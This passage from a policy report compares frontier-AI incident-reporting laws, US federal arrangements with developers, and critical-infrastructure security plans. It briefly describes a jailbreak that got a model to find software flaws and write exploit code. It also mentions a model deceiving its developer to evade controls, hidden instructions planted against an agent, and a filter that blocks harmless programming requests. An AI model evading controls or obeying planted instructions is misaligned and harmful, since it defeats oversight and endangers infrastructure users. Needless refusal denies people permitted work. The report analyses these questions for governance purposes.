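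China has since extended its rules to other products. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, lists requirements on labelling AI-generated content, on services that imitate human company and, since May 2026, on the responsible use of agents. The agent document is a set of "implementation opinions", which guide officials and companies but are not a statute and have no scale of fines of their own.

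South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Its frontier provisions cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry may investigate and order corrections, a power that matters far more to a frontier developer than the maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

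### When the clock starts

The laws differ most visibly in how quickly they require a report after something goes wrong.

| Law | Triggering event | Clock starts when | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (duties postponed) | Serious incident | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office in some cases | Set by each member state |
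| EU AI Act and Code, models with systemic risk | Serious incident involving the model | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | The developer discovers it | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate public authority | $1 million per violation |
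| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety incident | The developer determines that one has occurred | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China, generative AI measures | Unlawful content or misuse | The provider discovers it | No fixed number of days | Competent authorities | Depends on other laws |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | None specified for a separate incident report | Not applicable | None fixed | Ministry of Science and ICT receives the results of risk management | 30 million won |

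New York requires a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but the New York report can still be due later because its period starts only when the developer has determined that an incident occurred. If a company discovers strange behaviour on the first of the month and takes three weeks to decide what it was, California's deadline passes before New York's period begins. A company could therefore postpone its New York deadline by investigating slowly.

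The European rule for high-risk systems partly avoids this problem. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a report as soon as the provider has established that a causal link between the AI system and the incident is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The provider can submit an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate without delay. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. For an agent, that could mean preserving the exact model version, permissions and logs when engineers would instinctively want to patch everything at once.

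Signatories to the Code must look for incidents by following media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other companies a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Their incident reports have to cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, and the root cause. They must update the authorities every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The monitoring and the reporting channel help the developer learn of the blackout, but they still depend on the power company recognising that its agent was involved.

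The definitions may exclude the blackout anyway. California's critical safety incidents mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An agent that cut off 30,000 customers for a night without injuring anyone would fall short. In the EU, the two-day deadline applies to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A lawyer for the power company could argue that the disruption was reversible because power was restored.

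Californian law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt. The requirement applies if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is valuable because only the developer is likely to see such an event, and regulators would otherwise learn of it after a worse one. Reporting most other near misses is voluntary.

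The law on high-risk systems is unusual because it also sets a deadline for the state. A national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, and must notify the Commission immediately whether or not it has acted. The Act also required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission published only a draft for consultation, on 26 September, nearly eight weeks late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Act provides no penalty for the Commission's delay, although a company that missed a deadline by that much could face one.

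### How far laws divide responsibility in 24 countries

Few countries have assigned duties to everyone involved and then acted on them. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators of how prepared they are for frontier AI. The writing group came from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference, and a Cambridge researcher co-led the programme. The group split the indicators into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain kind of law exists, and looked for evidence in laws, official announcements and other public records.

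One indicator, on the boundaries of responsibility, covers five roles: developers, providers, deployers, end users and regulators. For each role, the researchers checked whether a law sets out obligations or, for regulators, duties and procedures. They also checked whether an authority had enforced those provisions, taken other action or issued formal guidance since 2024. A country reaches the top tier, S, if its laws cover all five roles and it has a record of action. Tier A requires at least four roles and a record of action, tier B at least three roles, and tier C at least one. All other countries are in tier D.

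About a quarter of the countries reached S or A, grades that the assessment treats as "relatively stable arrangements". Around a third reached them on the indicator for agents, which requires an official document specifically on agents, either limits on their permissions or human oversight of risky operations, and some regulatory action on a particular product.

Countries did much better at building institutions. The table gives the number in the top two tiers for several of the indicators.

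| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and shared evaluations | 14 |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| Registering AI systems, auditing them and detecting anomalies | 6 |
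| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

The pattern is plausible because a government can join a standards committee without confronting any company, but to control deployment it needs legal authority, technical staff and the willingness to use both. Incident reporting is also a demanding requirement, since a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record that an authority has handled an actual incident. Eighteen of the 24 countries did not meet all three conditions.

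The method's weaknesses particularly affect the responsibility indicator, which counts roles without judging what the obligations are. A duty to label synthetic images could count towards a developer's obligations just as a duty to prevent a catastrophe would. Formal guidance also counts as a record of action. A country whose laws cover four roles but whose regulator has never acted on them would be in tier B, and could move up to A by publishing guidance, without having held any company to account. The share of countries ready to assign responsibility after a serious frontier incident may therefore be lower than a quarter.

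The results may also understate the preparedness of governments that publish little, because a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they listed. The researchers chose countries partly based on whether enough public information was available, and only three of them have low or lower-middle incomes, so the results do not generalize to the rest of the world.

European regulations count separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one law can improve three countries' results. State and provincial rules can also count, so the United States may receive credit for a Californian duty that does not apply in Texas. The evidence stops at 31 August 2026. China was one of the countries assessed, and some contributors came from Chinese companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The researchers published their criteria, which makes favouritism easier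 to detect, and did not combine the results into national scores or rankings, which makes it less rewarding. A replication by an unconnected group would still be useful.

A more basic omission is that the neighbour's customers fit none of the five roles, since they did not develop, provide, deploy, use or regulate the agent. A country could reach the top tier without giving them a right to an explanation. Elsewhere, the World Internet Conference does recommend giving the public channels to report harm and receive a response. Its main principle for dividing responsibility is that each party's duties should follow its actual control, access to information and ability to respond. This is close to the test Liu and colleagues proposed for cloud computing, and it has the same difficulty with agents.

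### Enforcement and federal law in November 2026

Many of the penalties are new or cannot yet be imposed. Model providers' duties in the EU began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. California's law is in its first year, New York's has not taken effect, and South Korea's is in its grace period. It is too early to judge whether the rules work by the number of fines. Companies' published frameworks and risk reports are better evidence for now, although developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing frameworks before any law required them to.

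The American state laws also face opposition from the federal government. Federal law can displace state law (known as pre-emption) if Congress passes a statute to that effect or a court finds that the two conflict. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked for a proposal for national legislation.

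An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have overridden these laws. California's requirements therefore continue to apply, and New York's are still due to take effect in January. But developers have to plan for the possibility that a court or a future Congress will remove them.

California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident-reporting duty if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer could then meet its California duty by reporting under the federal rules.

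## How has the US federal government divided the work with developers?

The US has no federal statute on frontier AI, so officials have divided the work with developers through pledges, testing agreements, executive orders and, in June 2026, a letter that led to two of Anthropic's models being taken offline. Apart from that letter, nearly all of these arrangements let the developer decide whether to release a model.

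### Testing by agreement

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to President Biden. According to CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven*, they promised to have their own staff and outside experts test their models, to share information about risks with governments, and to restrict access to details of unreleased models. An executive order on AI followed later that year. Its entry in the AGORA policy database, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, describes the order as addressed mainly to government and now defunct.

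The commitments were hardly more durable, and Trump could not have enforced them when he returned to office. Shortly before his return, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Companies had made some progress on testing and security by then, though it was unclear how much was due to the pledge.

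Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave private companies the central role in American AI. That November, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* by Egan, Michaels and Withers. The report called the plan an ambitious foundation but also a high-level blueprint, because many of its initiatives still needed legal authority, detailed rules and money.

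CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated models under agreements with their developers and had carried out more than 40 assessments by May 2026. That spring it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for cybersecurity risks before release, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Officials from across the government could take part, including in classified settings. The administration had scrapped earlier security reviews as too burdensome, but it changed course after Anthropic declined to release a model called Claude Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding serious flaws in software.

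The agreements gave CAISI no authority over releases. It could tell a developer what it had found, but the developer decided whether to improve the product. It was also unclear what standards CAISI would use. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued that the centre needed to publish what it was testing for, not just the names of the companies it was working with. NIST's press release about the agreements later disappeared from its website.

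### The order of 2 June 2026

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House abruptly postponed Trump's next step, an executive order, in late May after inviting top AI executives. He signed a nearly identical text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June.

The order requires officials to develop a classified set of tests to measure how capable models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Officials may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not know exactly where the threshold is. Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, a model that could help design a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking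 would not be covered, although the developers' own frameworks treat biological weapons as one of the main dangers.

The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA also had to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, or by 1 August according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The framework lets developers ask whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it before everyone else.

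Early access is voluntary under the order, which directs officials to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" provide it. The National Law Review nevertheless called early access a "requirement". Officials could receive a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to other trusted partners. That date may be well before the public release. If partners were due to receive a model on 1 September, officials could have it from 2 August at the earliest.

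Developers don't need officials' approval to release a model either. Section 3(c) bars reading that part of the order as authorizing any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A developer could give the NSA its model for 30 days, be told that it was alarmingly capable, and still release it.

Law firms nonetheless saw the order as more than an invitation. Ropes & Gray (2026) described it as voluntary in form but pointed to the institutions it creates, including the classified benchmarks and a review period before release. The promise of no permits also had a less obvious limit. Section 3(c) only stops officials from basing a permit requirement on that section, while section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement.

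### Eighteen days offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

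At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. If the power company's agent had been running on Fable 5, the company would have lost it that evening without warning, even if all its staff were American.

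Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complied but objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic thought no developer could currently prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

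Anthropic's later tests supported its view of the Amazon report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, and outsiders could test most of them. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

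The government removed its controls on the models in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved entities. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards but stayed offline because it was meant for the general public. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

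By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. It also promised to give government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises go further than the government-notification clause that Anthropic had dropped from its own safety policy.

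### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis for the letter was weak. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

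Both powers depend on something being exported. Someone who uses Fable 5 from Toronto sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the model stays on a server. The department's export-control office had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked this power.

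For foreigners inside the United States, the department needed the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as exporting it to their home countries. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal essay in the Harvard Law Review, questions whether answering a prompt releases the technology, because the user never sees the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

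The department's best reply would be to point to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, giving someone access to the model is at least partly a transfer of technology. The essay responds that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on deemed exports still exempt that version. It concludes that the letter's legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

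The worldwide scope is even harder to justify. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But a risk from a few named countries doesn't explain a ban that covered a Canadian lawyer. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to decide whether the department could impose such controls again.

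### Why observers called the process improvised

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) called the episode a "pickup game", in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along because they had no shared facts or routine procedure. Good evidence supports this description. The government issued the letter without publishing it, and the public read the text only after Bloomberg obtained it four days later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control office, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The NSA and CISA therefore had no formal say in the letter, although Trump had given them central roles in assessing frontier models ten days before it was issued.

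Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK's AISI and private firms for weeks before the launch to look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards. But nobody had settled how serious a weakness would have to be for the government to act, or which agency would decide. Members of Congress questioned the department about its new use of export controls on AI in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) on 18 June.

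Because of the secrecy, outsiders also could not rule out worse motives. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and that some observers wondered whether the government was singling the company out. The government could have ended the speculation by publishing its reasons and saying what would satisfy it.

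The department's conduct was partly defensible. If it believed that anyone could unlock a powerful hacking tool, waiting weeks for several agencies to agree would have been risky, and it reversed the decision in 18 days. But the need to act quickly does not explain why it used a standard that it never stated.

Anthropic has begun drafting a standard for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposed scale measures how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. A shared scale would help officials, but these companies would be writing the test for when the government should interfere with their own products.

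Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted it to be based on a statute, with a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. In the meantime, the threat of another letter alone may change what companies do. On 26 June, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group of trusted partners first. It called this a short-term step. The June order had described such cooperation as voluntary, but a request is harder to refuse when it comes from a government that has just taken a competitor's models offline.

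### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement that relies mainly on companies checking themselves. The executives' companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although they run two of the largest clouds and had joined the 2023 commitments.

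The accord has four layers. It had no timetable at first, but CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that members of the administration's task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates.

| Layer | What it involves | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and keep them from getting into technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
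| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

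The third layer may be the most valuable because it covers whether the controls work, while Anthropic's existing outside check covers only its procedures. But the company hires the auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's own board. Companies also have only four weeks to find a firm that can audit a frontier developer, so some may appoint evaluators they already use.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law later. In the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended it as a balance between regulation and room to innovate, including on safety. Others objected to its vague language and to how heavily it relies on self-policing.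 The 3 December dates partly address the complaint about vagueness, since it is easy to tell whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be much harder to judge from outside whether its minimum standards are any good.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October to lead federal work on AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the accord's dates.

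Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael lead the Force. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and runs the working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Force, is responsible for building a system for developers to report incidents. The President's science advisers are to write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

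This assigns tasks more clearly than anything the federal government had done before, but the Force has so far received little new authority. Its first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but they had no new penalty to back up the warning.

Michael also promised a list of the laws and regulations that already apply to AI developers. On 4 November he expected the Force to publish it "in the next week or two", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. The Force does not appear to have published it by early December. The list would be modest but useful, because companies and the public could see which duties are already enforceable and where there are none. Michael was partly trying to head off legislation, because he worried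 that without a framework the public could trust, Congress would write a law that could "kill the industry".

### What the testing centre can manage

The government can do its part only if it can test the models, and the centre that does this is small. CAISI, now CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Egan and colleagues cite an expected investment in AI of as much as $320 billion by Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2025, which is 32,000 times the centre's annual budget. Most of that money pays for data centres and chips, so the ratio exaggerates the gap in expertise, but the centre still competes with these companies for the same researchers. A draft bill in Congress would raise the centre's budget to $100 million, as Transformer's *The best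 AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June.

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has since served as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

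In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement, so its effects are uncertain. The halt in publication makes the critics' fear more serious, because outsiders can't tell whether findings in unpublished reports have been softened.

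Even a well-funded centre would have difficulty testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. The power company's agent would have done well on such a test because it cleared the overload on its own network.

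Private evaluators can do some of this work, and the accord encourages companies to hire them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role that leaves for government testing. One possible role is assessing threats that require classified information, which a private firm may not have. Companies can also limit a private evaluator's access or end its contract, but the government's access to models is voluntary too, so a developer could also turn CAISI away.

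### Whether voluntary cooperation can last

The best argument for self-regulation is that the companies understand the technology and can change their standards faster than a legislature can pass a law. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the task force to let the six signatories form a self-regulatory organisation. He compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body that supervises American securities firms. Clayton knows that model well because he oversaw the authority when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

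Nguyen attaches conditions because he thinks nobody will trust six companies that both define safety and judge whether they have achieved it. He wants to add deployers from finance and health care, government laboratories and public-interest groups as members. If the companies rejected their advice on standards, these members could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer.

Unlike the AI version, the securities industry's self-regulatory body works under a regulator with legal power over it. Nguyen expects the Force to offer mostly voluntary guidance and to consider whether it needs stronger powers. Without a regulator, a self-regulatory body would depend on its members' willingness to punish one another.

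Egan and colleagues argue that companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the whole country. They expect that voluntarily sharing information with the government will probably become inadequate as transparency becomes more costly. For example, a developer that tells officials about a dangerous new capability may have to delay a product it has spent billions on, while a competitor that keeps quiet does not.

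Events since their report have not settled whether the prediction was right. Developers shared more with the government in 2026 than before, which seems to count against it. But some of the increase came after the Commerce Department had shut down two models, so it is weak evidence of what companies would do without that threat. The suspension may also have made candour riskier, since a report of a jailbreak could now take a company's product off the market.

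CNAS would keep voluntary sharing for now. It recommends making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks, funding it properly and protecting whistleblowers. It also wants the White House science office to plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case the voluntary kind proves inadequate. Such a plan would take little work to write, and it could have given officials a better-suited tool than export law when they grew worried about Fable 5.

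## What do sector security plans assign to whom?

Sector security plans divided security work between the federal government and private companies long before the government began testing AI models. A federal agency writes each plan for one industry, such as electricity or banking, in consultation with the companies that own the equipment. The plans assign agencies specific tasks on a two-year cycle but leave companies most decisions about their own equipment. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a separate division of roles for AI in critical infrastructure, which is weaker than the sector plans because it is voluntary.

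### How agencies and companies make a plan

The government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Each has a sector risk management agency, which leads security work with the sector's companies. The Department of Energy does this for energy and the Treasury for finance. DHS, acting through CISA, has led or co-led ten of the 16, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

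| Body | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sector risk management agency | One federal agency, sometimes two | Assesses the sector's risks, writes the plan and deals with companies day to day |
| Sector coordinating council | Companies that own or run the infrastructure | Advises the agency on the risk assessment and the plan |
| Government coordinating council | Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial agencies | Coordinates the authorities, with the lead agency in the chair |
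| Information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) | Mostly companies in the sector | Collects and passes on information about threats |
| CISA, as national coordinator | Not a council | Assesses risks that cross sectors and reviews the requirements that agencies propose |

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22, 2024) sets out the procedure for sector security plans. In electricity, the Department of Energy would first identify the most serious risks to the sector, including its dependence on other sectors. It would then write a plan that ranks those risks, lists the work for the next two years, explains how the sector will share information and sets objective measures of success. From the second round onwards, it would also have to review progress on the previous plan. The Secretary of Homeland Security uses all the sector plans and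 CISA's assessment of cross-sector risks to write a national plan for the president.

The agency must consult the companies' council at both stages but does not need the council's agreement. It must also propose minimum security requirements for the sector and a way to put them into effect. If it lacks the legal power to put them into effect, it must draft a request to Congress. Biden's memorandum said that voluntary measures had reduced risk over the previous decade but that more was needed.

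Accountability is clearer for agencies than for companies. Each lead agency must name a senior official, of assistant secretary rank or higher, who is accountable for all its work on the sector. Companies have "primary responsibility" for risks to their own assets, and the government's general policy is to support and guide them.

That division works badly when the damage spreads beyond the company. The Congressional Research Service describes a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan in January 2019, on the coldest day of the year. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas system from collapsing, and carmakers had to halt production. The owner, Consumers Energy, investigated and concluded that it had maintained the equipment properly and that high winds had made a routine venting process hazardous. Even if that is right, other businesses lost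 money because of a risk they did not manage, much like the neighbour's customers in the blackout.

AI has no sector of its own. The Congressional Research Service notes that NSM-22 added no new sectors, although DHS had raised the possibility in 2022 of adding space and the bioeconomy. Frontier developers and cloud providers fit best in the information technology sector, which includes software developers and service providers. CISA leads that sector, while the Department of Energy leads the energy sector, which includes both utilities in the blackout. The risk that many utilities depend on the same model therefore falls mainly under CISA's cross-sector assessment, which is supposed to cover technologies that several sectors rely on.

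### Which directives still stand

President Clinton began the partnership in 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which relied on voluntary cooperation. In December 2003, President Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7, which focused on identifying and protecting important assets and guided policy for about a decade. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21 followed in 2013 and defined the 16 sectors. President Biden replaced it with NSM-22 on 30 April 2024, as Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* explains.

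NSM-22 appears to be the only one of these that is still the main policy. The law firm was unsure whether the memorandum's requirements would survive under Trump, but the Congressional Research Service still cited it as current policy in March 2026. A year earlier, Trump had signed an order that called for state and local governments to take on more of the work, and had told his national security adviser to write new policy documents. Those documents were not available when the Service published its report.

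Congress wrote the lead agencies' roles and responsibilities into the defence authorisation act for 2021, which gives them a firmer basis than a directive. A president could change the two-year planning cycle but could not abolish those basic duties without Congress.

### The Homeland Security framework for AI

DHS and its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board published the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* on 14 November 2024. The department's notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), allowed the board up to 35 members besides the Secretary of Homeland Security, who chaired it without a vote. The Secretary appointed the members for two-year terms and could remove them. They could advise the Secretary but not make decisions.

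The board's members were leaders from private industry, academia, civil society and the public sector, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library's summary *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. They served as representatives rather than as special government employees. Representatives normally speak for an organisation or interest, so companies had a direct way to influence the advice. Because the subject was sensitive, DHS exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires advisory groups to hold open meetings and involve the public.

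The board found that everyone who supplies or uses AI in critical infrastructure needed clear guidance. The framework therefore divides voluntary responsibilities among five roles: cloud and compute providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. These responsibilities fall into five areas, including securing the environments in which AI runs and deploying it safely. Morrison Foerster (2025) considered the framework more targeted and practical than earlier federal guidance. Including civil society also improved on the usual lists of suppliers and customers, because civil society groups could speak for the people who depend on the infrastructure.

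The framework's three classes of risk are AI misuse, attacks on AI systems, and design flaws, according to Water Power Magazine. These cover most versions of the blackout. The vengeful employee's order would be misuse, the criminal's hidden instructions would be an attack, and the misread forecast would probably count as a design flaw. The original control incident has no class of its own and would also have to count as a design flaw, even though it might call for a different response, such as checking every other agent that runs on the same model.

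According to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*, DHS described the framework as written "by and for" companies at each layer of the AI supply chain, along with the civil society and public bodies that protect consumers. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported that then-Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said industry had been "intensely engaged" in writing it. He left adoption to companies.

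That probably made the framework easier for companies to accept, but it also meant that no authority could penalise a company for ignoring it and no deadline in it was binding. Dividing duties by role also does not settle who leads when an incident involves several roles. After the blackout, the developer, the cloud provider and the power company could each do their own part and still disagree about who should coordinate the repair or speak to the neighbour.

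### What happened to the framework and the advisory bodies

The framework came out only about two months before the administration that wrote it left office. DHS does not appear to have withdrawn it formally, and in March 2025 CISA still listed it among its *Partner AI Publications*. But Alston & Bird notes that the framework was meant to complement earlier measures, including Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is now defunct. CISA's strategic plan of October 2026 mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller's *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (2026). Companies can still follow the framework, but there is little sign that the government is promoting it.

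The board also depended partly on the 2023 order. DHS had cited the Homeland Security Act as a second legal basis, and that Act would have allowed the Secretary to extend the board every two years. An extension would have been due around April 2026, but DHS does not appear to have announced one. It is unclear whether the department formally dissolved the board or stopped using it.

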